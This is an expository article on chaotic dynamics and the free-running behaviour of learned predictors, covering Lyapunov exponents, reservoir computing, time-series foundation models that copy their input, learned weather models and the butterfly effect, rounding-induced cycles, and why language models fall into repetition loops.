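A point that follows these equations circles one of two lobes a few times, crosses to the other, and keeps switching at irregular intervals without repeating its path. The two lobes together form the attractor.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate. If they start a tiny distance d(0) apart, their distance at time t is about

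d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

A positive exponent means chaos. On a cycle attractor the largest exponent is zero, because neighbouring runs neither separate nor merge on average. For the Lorenz system it is about 0.91 per unit of time, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ln(1,000,000)/0.91, or roughly 15 time units. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 7.6 units. Researchers often measure time in Lyapunov times, 1/λ, which is 1.1 units here.

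To compare long-run statistics, a program can divide the space of possible states into boxes and count how often each run visits each box. If pᵢ is the real system's share of time in box i and qᵢ is the dream's share, a common distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose there are only two boxes, one for positive x and one for negative x. The Lorenz equations are symmetrical, so a long real run spends half its time in each box. A dream with a 60:40 split has a distance of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.02. A 90:10 split gives 0.51. A dream that never leaves one side gives an infinite distance, so programs need some way to smooth over empty boxes.

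*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) uses 30 intervals for each variable, which makes 27,000 boxes for a three-variable system like Lorenz's. It also shows how soon an ordinary error score stops being useful. Two runs of the same Lorenz equations, started close together, differed by 0.09 on average over a short stretch but by 1.12 over a longer one.

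The box distance doesn't depend on the order in which a dream visits the boxes, so researchers also compare Lyapunov exponents or the power spectrum, which describes how much of the movement happens at each frequency.

### From real input to free running

Some of the clearest results come from reservoir computing, a method that uses a large random network, the reservoir, whose internal connections never change. Training adjusts only the output weights, which turn the network's state into a prediction. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors*, built a reservoir of 300 artificial neurons and gave it 5,000 measurements from the Lorenz system. If u(t) is the measurement and r(t) the state of the network, the next state is

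r(t+Δt) = tanh[A · r(t) + W · u(t)]

where A holds the connections within the network, W feeds in the data, and tanh is a function that keeps each value between −1 and 1. A standard statistical fit, linear regression, then finds the output weights that best recover each measurement from the network's state. This way of training is teacher forcing.

To start a dream, the researchers disconnected the data and put the network's own prediction, v(t), in its place:

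r(t+Δt) = tanh[A · r(t) + W · v(t)]

Two reservoir networks differed only in their spectral radius, a number that sets how strongly a network's last state affects its next one. Both predicted the Lorenz system well at first and then departed from the true path, as any imperfect model of a chaotic system must. With a spectral radius of 1.2, the dream kept switching between the two lobes, as the real system does. With 1.45, it fell into a cycle in which z rose to about 30 every time.

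| Lyapunov exponent | Lorenz system | Dream, radius 1.2 | Dream, radius 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Third | −14.6 | −10.5 | −9.9 |

The two dreams differ clearly in their largest exponent, although their short-term forecasts had both looked useful. The third exponent is wrong even in the good dream. It describes how quickly nearby paths collapse onto the attractor, which is so thin in that direction that the data contain little information about that rate.

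The method also worked on a much larger system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a pattern that changes chaotically along a line. A reservoir of 9,000 neurons gave good forecasts for about five Lyapunov times and then continued with a realistic pattern and power spectrum. A smaller reservoir with a badly chosen spectral radius again forecast well at first but then produced the wrong long-run behaviour.

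### Why a good forecaster can end in a false cycle

*Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (Lu, Hunt and Ott, 2018) explains why some attempts succeed and others fail. While real data drive a reservoir, its state soon depends only on the state of the Lorenz system, not on how the network started. The network may have 2,000 neurons, but the data confine it to a thin set of states that mirrors the three-variable attractor. If those states contain enough information and the regression fits well, the short-term forecasts will be good.

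To keep the right statistics, a long dream also needs small departures from that thin set to shrink, so that the network stays close to it. In free running, slight errors in the predictions push the network a little way off the set, and if these departures grow, the dream eventually leaves for some other attractor. Training doesn't test whether they shrink, because real data keep returning the network to the set.

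Lu and colleagues measured the growth of these departures with a second kind of Lyapunov exponent, the transverse exponent, which covers only movements away from the set. They varied the input strength, which scales the data entering the network. At 0.014 the dream behaved like the Lorenz system throughout. At 0.012 it was just as accurate for the first 10 or so time units, but later ended in a cycle that alternated between a high and a low peak and was not part of the real attractor. The transverse exponent became positive as the input strength fell below about 0.013. Of the strengths they tried, the dream escaped at all those where the exponent was positive, and only at those.

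An unstable dream can look stable for a long time. If the transverse exponent were 0.05, a departure of 0.001 would take ln(1,000)/0.05, or about 138 time units, to grow to 1, so someone who stopped watching after 100 units would miss the instability.

In these experiments, adding a very small penalty for large output weights during training fixed the problem. It kept the transverse exponent negative over a wide range of input strengths in ten random networks. Without the penalty, the results varied much more from one network to another.

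### Forecasts that copy their input

A reservoir has to be trained on the system it will imitate, but time-series foundation models train on a large collection of different series, such as traffic counts and electricity use, and can then continue a series they have never seen. Their only information about the new system is the seed, usually a few hundred or a few thousand measurements.

Some of these models do surprisingly well on chaotic systems by copying from the seed, which requires no understanding of the systems. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes how Chronos, one of the best-known models, often finds a stretch of the seed that resembles the most recent measurements and copies what came after it. An induction head in a language model does something similar with words. Zhang and Gilpin turned the idea into a program that needs no training. Suppose the seed has 512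 points and the last few most resemble the points ending at number 400. The program copies points 401 to 512 as its forecast, then keeps repeating those 112 points, so a forecast made this way always ends in a cycle.

Zhang and Gilpin compared this copying program with six foundation models on 135 chaotic systems, from 20 starting points each. Given a seed of 512 points, the program stayed close to the true trajectory for an average of 2.15 Lyapunov times, against 1.68 for Chronos and about 1 or less for three others. Its 300-point forecasts also came closest to the real attractors. Chronos did better than the program when the seed was short, so Chronos must also use methods besides copying, such as continuing a recent trend.

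Several of the other models failed differently. Their forecasts oscillated less and less and soon flattened out near the average, which in a long dream amounts to a fixed point. Zhang and Gilpin trace this to training that minimises squared error. If a value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, forecasting 0 minimises the expected squared error, even though 0 never occurs. The expected squared error is 1 for a forecast of 0 and 2 for a forecast of either possible value. Chronos avoids this because it divides the range of values into tokens and learns a probability for each, as a language model does.

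### Can a small model do better?

Hemmer and Durstewitz designed their model, DynaMix, for long-run behaviour. It combines ten small recurrent networks and has only about 10,000 weights. A separate part of the model compares the current state with the seed and sets how much each network contributes to the next step. They trained it on simulated data from 34 chaotic or cyclic systems, using a compromise between teacher forcing and free running. DynaMix ran on its own predictions, but after every ten steps the training program replaced them with values from the data. This exposed the model to its own errors during training without letting them grow out of control. Replacing this method with ordinary training made the results much worse.

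The researchers tested DynaMix on 54 other systems with free runs of 10,000 steps. It matched the real attractors and power spectra better than all the foundation models in the comparison. On the Lorenz system, the same estimation method gave a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.87 for the real system, 0.96 for DynaMix's dream and 0.02 for the dream from Chronos, which was repeating a pattern from its seed. When the researchers changed the Lorenz system's settings so that it ran in a cycle, DynaMix produced a cycle too, so it doesn't make everything chaotic.

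Models trained specifically on each test system were still competitive with DynaMix, and reservoir computers had a lower median box distance across the 54 systems (1.3 against 3.8). On real measurements, DynaMix had a smaller distance than Chronos for soil temperature (0.66 against 4.78) and air pressure (0.39 against 6.68), but a larger one for road traffic (0.81 against 0.40), which has a strong weekly cycle that a model can reproduce by copying.

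Zhang and Gilpin compared several methods, including DynaMix, and their result was less favourable to it. They gave each method 512 points from each system and had it generate another 9,488. They then checked whether systems with a higher value on a given measure in reality also had a higher value in the dreams. One measure was the fractal dimension, which describes how much of the space an attractor fills and is about 2.06 for Lorenz.

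| Method | Correlation for fractal dimension | Correlation for largest Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying program | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| DynaMix | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chronos | 0.12 | 0.27 |

One reason for the disagreement may be that Zhang and Gilpin's main tests gave the models one variable at a time, while DynaMix works best when given all the variables together. But DynaMix's training systems came from the same published collection as Zhang and Gilpin's test systems, which should have helped it.

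The copying program's success weakens the case for using long-run statistics as evidence of learning. A long enough recording of a chaotic system contains the right states in the right proportions, so a program that replays it will reproduce them. The Lyapunov exponent can mislead too, because a repeating sequence has a true exponent of zero, but an estimate from a limited stretch of it can be positive if the copied stretch is chaotic. A better test is whether the model can produce correct behaviour that the seed doesn't contain. Hemmer and Durstewitz tested this in a simple two-variable system by starting DynaMix from states outside the range of its seed, and the model still moved towards the correct cycle.

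Copying also becomes impractical as systems get more complicated. In a seed of L points from an attractor of dimension d, the distance to the closest match shrinks roughly as L^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes about four times as much data for the Lorenz system, but about a million times as much for an attractor with 20 dimensions. Today's learned weather models train on about 40 years of data and outperform the best physics-based models on many standard scores, even though arguments like the one above once made forecasting the weather from past records seem impossible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such forecasting would take 10³⁰ years of data.

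### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

A typical learned weather model takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. It makes longer forecasts by free running. Its training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether one such model, Pangu-Weather, had learned how air moves or only which weather maps tend to follow one another. They started from an average of many winters or summers, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and added a disturbance. The model would have changed the average even without the disturbance, so at each step they subtracted the change it would have made to the undisturbed average. Any remaining change had to come from the disturbance.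 They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled that out.

The effects spread outwards at realistic speeds. One experiment lowered the pressure surfaces in one region of the middle atmosphere without adding a matching wind, a combination that hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. Over the next few hours the wind strengthened and turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere, and by six hours it was blowing around the low rather than into it.

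In another experiment, they placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Systems with pressure less than about 5 hectopascals below normal never developed, while stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that had previously intensified died out. The model also produced realistic winter storms over the Pacific and the expected wave pattern from steady heating in the tropics.

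Copying whole weather maps from the training data can't easily explain these results, because none of those maps looked like the starting states. But Hakim and Masanam judged most of the results by whether they broadly agreed with theory and earlier research, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They could therefore have missed smaller errors in the strength or timing of the responses.

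### The missing butterfly effect

Pangu-Weather does much worse on another test of physical behaviour. In the 1963 Lorenz system, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, so better measurements can always extend the forecast. In the atmosphere, errors at smaller scales grow faster. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems 1,000 kilometres across to the whole globe, 2.5 days to spread from 500 kilometres to 1,000, and half as much time for each smaller step. The total time, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, never exceeds ten days, even if the error starts at the size of a butterfly. Researchers call this limit the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

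Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran several forecasts from almost identical starting conditions. The differences grew quickly in a physics-based model but slowly in the learned one. In a summary for LMU Munich, they concluded that the learned model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. Their follow-up, *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested several models with different designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Small errors grew no faster in some models, and grew faster in others only because of numerical noise. Selz and Craig describe how, in physics-based simulations, tiny errors start in areas of rising, condensing air and reach the largest scales after about two weeks.

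Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to coarse training data. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest movements, and a model that predicts 24 hours at a time gets no data on what happens in between. Such a model can learn the average influence of small movements on large ones without learning how errors in the small ones grow.

They tested this idea on another Lorenz system, which has 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on different versions of the data. Training on only the slow variables at widely spaced times gave good forecasts, but large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Training on every variable at the shortest interval made small errors grow quickly, much as they do in the real equations, but the forecast error was about seven times larger.

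Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It consists of four separately trained networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network showed rapid growth of small errors but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Part of this difference may arise simply because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, so its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate. The 1-hour network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect.

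The same researchers also trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out differences, then amplify every error. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an equivalent network trained to predict forwards. In the Lorenz experiments, networks trained on complete data could not predict backwards.

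### The right energy, moving the wrong way

The newest weather models generate many possible forecasts from one starting point, so their developers train them to produce a realistic spread. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them by running 50 five-day forecasts with each, all starting on 26 June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts gradually moved to larger scales, as they should.

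The models did worse at small scales. For features about 400 kilometres across, forecasts from NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines learned parts with physical equations, began with less than a tenth of the expected spread, and their spread stayed too small. The other three models began with about as much spread as the physics-based comparison ever reached at that scale, so the experiment couldn't show whether a much smaller initial error would have grown fast enough in them.

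Chen and colleagues also measured the wind's energy at each scale. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, the three models without physical equations, had realistic amounts, but they did not reproduce the real atmosphere's net transfer of energy from smaller features to larger ones. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up at the smallest scales instead. NeuralGCM-ENS reproduced the transfer but had too little energy in medium-sized features, so a check of the amounts alone would have ranked it below the other three.

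### Dreams that last for years

Five days is too short to show whether such flaws affect the dream's climate. A small surplus of energy at each step might level off, or it might accumulate until the dream no longer resembles weather. Lu and colleagues' reservoirs show that one-step accuracy is not enough to predict which will happen, because the outcome depends on whether the model corrects or amplifies small departures from realistic states.

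Some learned models keep realistic statistics over long runs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to climate emulators, which learn from the output of detailed physics-based simulations and can closely reproduce important statistics of those simulations. Coarse data may help, because the emulator doesn't have to follow the fast, small movements through which errors grow. In early experiments, the backward models eventually became unstable or unphysical on long runs into the past, though much more slowly than the true equations do when run backward.

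Matching today's climate is also easier than predicting a different one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that simple learned models with some variables missing have failed to respond correctly to outside changes, which for the climate would include rising carbon dioxide. A program that replayed the last 40 years of weather would match the statistics of those years almost perfectly, but it could never produce a year warmer than the hottest one on record.

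## Must a free-running predictor end in a loop?

Zhang and Gilpin's copying program always ends in a cycle because it repeats a single stretch of the seed. Any program with a fixed rule and a limited number of possible states must also cycle eventually, whatever it has learned. But the cycle can take anywhere from a thousand steps to far longer than the age of the universe to begin, so this fact explains only some loops.

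### A fixed rule and a limited number of states

Suppose a system has N possible states and a deterministic rule, so each state always leads to the same next state. Starting at s₀ and applying the rule N times gives a list, s₀ to s_N, with N + 1 entries. Only N different states exist, so at least one must appear twice, at positions i and j, with i < j. Since s_i and s_j are the same state, the same states follow both, and the system repeats the j − i states from s_i to s_{j−1} forever. If j = i + 1, it has reached a fixed point.

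N steps is the worst case. A more typical figure comes from assuming that each state's successor is chosen at random, once, and then kept. Until a state recurs, every step lands on a random state, as in the birthday problem. The chance of no repeat in n steps is about e^(−n²/2N). Summing these chances over all n gives the average time to the first repeat, which is about √(πN/2), or 1,250 steps for a million states. On average, half of these steps lead up to the cycle and half belong to it.

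*Random mapping statistics* analyses about twenty properties of such random rules. The estimate also works for some rules that involve no chance. *Pseudorandomness and Dynamics of Fermat Quotients* (2010) tests it on a rule from number theory, using 12,851 prime numbers p. The first repeat came after 1.24√p steps on average, close to the predicted 1.25√p.

### Why text loops sooner than the proof requires

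A language model's state is its whole context. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, it has roughly T^K states (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*). GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. If its greedy rule were random, a state would first repeat after about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ tokens. In Kwon and Zou's study, DeepSeek's loops began after about 3,000 characters, or several hundred tokens.

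No state can recur before the window is full, because each new token makes the context longer. A text that contains "I love you" three times is a different input from one that contains it twice, and the proof doesn't rule out a model writing something else the hundredth time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point that the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones only after the text outgrows the window.

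After that, a greedy loop can become permanent. Suppose a model with a window of 2,048 tokens repeats a 12-token phrase. Once the repetition is 2,060 tokens long, the window holds exactly what it held 12 tokens earlier, and the loop can never end.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that greedy decoding must become periodic if the program drops the oldest tokens when the context window is full. It calls repetitive looping "a direct consequence" of having finitely many states. The proof is sound, but for a model like GPT-3 it guarantees a cycle only within about 10⁹⁶²⁸ steps, so it can't explain a loop on the first page. The proof also assumes that the rule for choosing the next token stays the same throughout, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that greedy decoding is deterministic only if the weights, prompt, settings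 and numerical environment are fixed.

Loops can also come early when the context doesn't grow. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, the chains typically reached a single sentence or a short cycle after a few rounds. There are far too many possible sentences for the chains to repeat one this soon by chance, so the models must have turned many different sentences into the same few. Something similar happened with very short contexts in Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), where eight of 17 models with a two-token context each went from many random starts to one repeated token.

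### Cycles caused by rounding

The equations of a chaotic system can produce a path that never repeats, but a computer stores each value with a limited number of digits. A simulation of such a system therefore has finitely many states and must end in a cycle if its rule is deterministic.

The most extreme case is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In exact arithmetic, the rule is chaotic. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, 0.1 and 0, where it stays. A number with 50 binary digits reaches 0 in at most 50 steps.

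Most chaotic rules last longer because each step introduces new rounding errors. Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, studied the rule

x → 2x + 0.5x(1 − x), dropping the whole part

on a grid of 16,777,216 evenly spaced values. All but two of the starting values led to one cycle of 5,300 steps. That is about the size the random-rule estimate suggests, since √N is 4,096. With one value fewer in the grid, there were ten cycles, and the most popular attracted only 45% of the starts. Lanford also tried 1,000 starts in double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, which gives about 10¹⁶ values. About half of these runs ended in a cycle of 27,627,856 steps.

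Such a cycle can still have the right long-run statistics, as can the output of Zhang and Gilpin's copying program. Lanford divided the range into 200 intervals and found that the main double-precision cycle visited each very nearly as often as theory predicts for the exact system.

By contrast, 890 of 1,000 double-precision runs of another chaotic rule, x → 1 − 2x², settled at −1, although almost no run of the exact system does so. Whenever x comes within about a hundred-millionth of 0, the next value is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and every value after that is −1.

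Cycles caused by rounding get longer as a system gains variables. In *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (2023), Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues simulated the 1996 Lorenz system, which can have four or more variables, using 16-bit numbers with only about three significant digits. The longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables, 294,995 with five and 32.9 billion with nine. If the trend continued, a climate model with a million variables would have cycles of around 10^100,000 steps. That is a huge extrapolation from very small systems, and Klöwer and colleagues warn that the growth may be weaker in other systems. Even so, rounding is unlikely to make a dream of the whole atmosphere start repeating within a few simulated years.

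Cycle length depends more on the dimension of the attractor than on the number of variables. If a computer can distinguish values a distance ε apart, an attractor of dimension d contains roughly ε^(−d) distinguishable states, and the square-root rule gives cycles of about ε^(−d/2) steps. For the 1963 Lorenz system, d is about 2.06, so a precision of one part in 1,000 gives cycles of roughly 1,200 steps, and one part in 10¹⁶ gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps.

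### When small errors shrink

A dream can also settle long before a chance repeat is likely, because the rule brings different states closer together. Whether this happens near a fixed point s* depends on what the rule F does to a small error e:

F(s* + e) ≈ s* + J · e

The Jacobian, J, contains the derivatives of the rule F at the fixed point. With one variable, J is the slope of F there. The fixed point attracts nearby states if the slope is between −1 and 1, and repels them if it is steeper.

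The logistic map, x → r · x(1 − x), shows both cases. Its nonzero fixed point is 1 − 1/r, where the slope is 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so an error of 0.01 becomes −0.008, then 0.0064, and dies out. At r = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so errors near the fixed point grow, but the system settles into a cycle that alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. A small error in that cycle shrinks to about 16% of its size every two steps, so the cycle is stable. Above about r = 3.57, most values of r give chaos.

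Rounding can also keep a run at a fixed point that should repel it. Klöwer and colleagues saw this in 16-bit simulations of the logistic map, where the computer rounded small departures back to the fixed point.

With many variables, J usually has several eigenvectors, which are directions along which each step multiplies an error by a fixed number, the eigenvalue μ. After k steps, the error has been multiplied by μᵏ. All small errors eventually shrink if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, but almost all of them eventually grow if even one is larger. For a cycle of k states, the same test applies to k steps taken together.

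The eigenvalues also determine how a system approaches a fixed point. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, after ten steps 35% of the error remains along the first direction and 0.1% along the second, so the remaining error lies almost entirely along the direction that shrinks more slowly.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to language models whose output is fed back as continuous values rather than as a chosen token. At high temperatures, differences between states shrink. As the temperature approaches zero, the process becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token and ends in a cycle of tokens. Other settings produced repeated doublings of the cycle's length, as in the logistic map, and chaos, so a feedback loop in a language model doesn't have to settle into a fixed state or a repeating cycle.

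### A repetition attractor in a diffusion model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a stable state of this kind in ELF, a family of text generators (*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*). Like Kang and colleagues' video models, ELF uses diffusion. It removes noise from the whole text at once, over 64 steps in the main experiments, and works with continuous values that it converts into words only at the end. At each step it estimates the finished text and feeds that estimate into the next step, which is known as self-conditioning. These texts aren't strictly dreams, since the feedback runs from one draft of the whole text to the next rather than from word to word, but the same mathematics of fixed points applies.

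ELF's texts were unusually repetitive. In texts from ELF-B, the model the researchers studied most, an average of 7.28% of four-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same text. The rate was above 1.92% in 90% of ELF-B's texts, but in only 5% of BBC news articles.

To test whether self-conditioning caused the repetition, Zhang and colleagues varied only its strength. Stronger self-conditioning led to more repetitive texts, and a model trained without it produced almost no repetition.

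Freezing the other inputs at various points in the process and repeatedly applying the feedback brought the model's estimate, averaged over all positions in the text, close to a fixed point. The largest eigenvalue stayed below 1. As the text became repetitive, one direction increasingly dominated the feedback. Texts whose feedback lay further along this direction contained more repetition.

The researchers estimated a "repetition direction" by comparing the feedback in the most and least repetitive quarters of a set of texts. Subtracting a small amount of this direction at every step reduced ELF-B's repetition from 7.28% to 4.48%, with almost no change in grammar. Subtracting random directions didn't reliably reduce repetition, which suggests that this particular direction contributes to it.

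The intervention only partly worked, however, since 74% of the texts still exceeded the threshold derived from news articles. The mathematical analysis is also limited, as it holds only near the fixed point. It assumes that J is symmetric and that the partly cleaned text doesn't respond to the feedback, although in a real run the text does respond.

### What random sampling changes

A model that samples its tokens can return to a state and then continue differently. Such a model is a Markov chain, a system in which the current state determines only the probability of each possible next state.

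Suppose a toy model has three tokens, A, B and C. After A, it gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. After B, it gives A 0.6 and C 0.4. After C, it always continues with A. Greedy decoding from A produces ABABAB forever and never reaches C.

To find how often C appears under plain sampling, let a be the long-run share of As. B appears only after A and follows 60% of As, so its share is 0.6a. C follows 40% of As and 40% of Bs, so its share is 0.4(a + 0.6a), or 0.64a. The three shares add up to one, so a is 1/2.24, or 44.6%, and C's share is 28.6%.

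| Decoding rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 44.6% | 26.8% | 28.6% |
| T = 0.5 | 45.2% | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| T = 0.1 | 49.6% | 48.7% | 1.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Every row uses the same model. Its probabilities make C more common than B, so the endless ABAB comes from the decoding rule. A loop can also come from the model's probabilities. If the model gave B a probability of 0.999 after A, and A the same after B, even plain sampling would produce about 1,000 tokens of ABAB on average before the first C.

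The shares under plain sampling are the chain's stationary distribution, which means that if the three tokens have these probabilities at one step, they have them at the next step too. Zekri and colleagues prove that a language model with a finite window also has exactly one stationary distribution if every token always has a nonzero probability. Contexts shorter than the window are transient because the model never returns to them. Any full window can eventually follow any other, so sampling can always leave a loop.

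A model that reaches its stationary distribution need not fall into a deterministic loop, although Zekri and colleagues suggest in a 2025 revision of the paper that it should. A well-shuffled pack of cards has reached its stationary distribution, in which every order is equally likely, but further shuffling still changes the order. The toy model also keeps producing Cs at irregular intervals after its probabilities have settled.

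The proof also gives little idea of how long a model will stay in a loop. Its bound on the time to approach the stationary distribution depends on ε, here the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. With 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible windows, ε can't be larger than 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, so the bound is useless for any text a person could read.

Zekri and colleagues show the effect of temperature with a tiny network trained on zeros and ones, with a window of three digits and 14 states. At a temperature of 2, the network reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps. At a temperature of 1 it took 300 steps, and at 0.2 it had not reached that distribution after a million.

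Random rounding can break a loop only if it can change the next value. Klöwer and colleagues tried stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. This usually freed simulations from rounding cycles. But in a 16-bit version of a rule that multiplies x by a constant and keeps only the fractional part, most runs landed on exactly 0 by chance within a few thousand steps and stayed there, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

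Top-p sampling can similarly trap a language model in a loop. If the next token in the loop always has a probability of at least p, sampling excludes every other token and becomes greedy decoding. Kwon and Zou used p = 0.9, which may be one reason more than 96% of their loops continued to the token limit.

### Measuring the collapse of a text

A program can find exact loops by searching for repeated phrases, but a text can also become monotonous without repeating itself word for word. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measure this kind of monotony with a tool from chaos theory. They represent each point in a text by the log probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. Two points are close if these probabilities are similar, even if the preceding words differ.

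Let S(ε) be the share of all pairs of points that are less than a distance ε apart. The correlation dimension d describes how this share falls as ε gets smaller:

S(ε) ∝ ε^d

For points spread along a line, halving ε halves the number of close pairs, so d = 1. For points spread over a surface, halving ε quarters the number, so d = 2. An exact cycle has d = 0 because it returns to the same points, and these repeats count as close pairs however small ε becomes.

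Articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy had an average dimension of 6.27, compared with more than ten for randomly shuffled text and 1.83 for obviously repetitive text. The last figure is above zero, probably because the context keeps growing and the model's probabilities keep shifting as the repetitions accumulate.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately bad answers to 20 general questions, and scored all the answers with another model.

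| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

The dimension was lower for all three kinds of bad answer, while perplexity fell for two and rose for the third. A low dimension therefore indicates that the text has a fault, but not which one.

GPT-4o wrote those answers on request, so they don't show what happens when a model collapses on its own. In a test closer to a dream, eight models received 512 tokens of random English names and continued the list for another 512. The average dimension ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.89 for two larger models, Yi1.5-34B and InternLM2.5-20B. The models ranked in almost the same order on a separate test of long text completion, but with so few models, size could explain much of the agreement.

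Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden, usually irreversible collapse onto an attractor of lower dimension. Their measurements show that degenerate texts cover a narrower range of predictions, which is not quite the same as collapsing onto an attractor. To show that a loop is an attractor, researchers would also have to disturb it and see whether the model returns to it.

### Which loops are forced?

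A loop is unavoidable only if the predictor's complete state recurs and its rule for the next step is deterministic. The greedy sequence ABAB meets both conditions after two tokens. Any other greedily generated text meets them once its repetition has filled the context window and completed one more cycle.

Piekniewski's red curb almost certainly didn't come from a chance repeat of the network's whole state. PVM's lowest layer alone passes on 12,544 values (49 from each of 256 units), so such a repeat would take far too long. The network must have drawn different states towards the curb. It would do so if small errors shrank there, but Piekniewski didn't measure whether they did. The false cycles in Lu and colleagues' reservoirs weren't chance repeats either, and arose because small departures from the real attractor grew.

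The loops in Kwon and Zou's texts were not forced at the start either, because the contexts were still growing and the program was choosing tokens at random. For a phrase to keep repeating up to the token limit under those conditions, the model must have given very high probability to each next word of the loop.

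## Why do language models start repeating themselves?

People hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a rate of 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Yet under greedy decoding, a model they trained on these articles wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then kept repeating it. Researchers have blamed the decoding rule, the training data and the parts of the network that copy earlier text, with good evidence for each.

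### The most probable text is repetitive

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) brought the problem to wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million weights) continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens under several decoding rules. They counted a text as stuck if it ended in a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

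Beam search, one of the rules, extends several candidate texts at once (16 in the table), keeps the most probable ones at each step and returns the best at the end. The last column gives GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text.

| Source of the text | Stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
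| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Text produced by plain sampling looped no more often than text written by people. So over 200 tokens, GPT-2's probabilities alone didn't cause loops, but always choosing the most likely token did. This may not hold for longer texts, because the loops Kwon and Zou found began much later on average.

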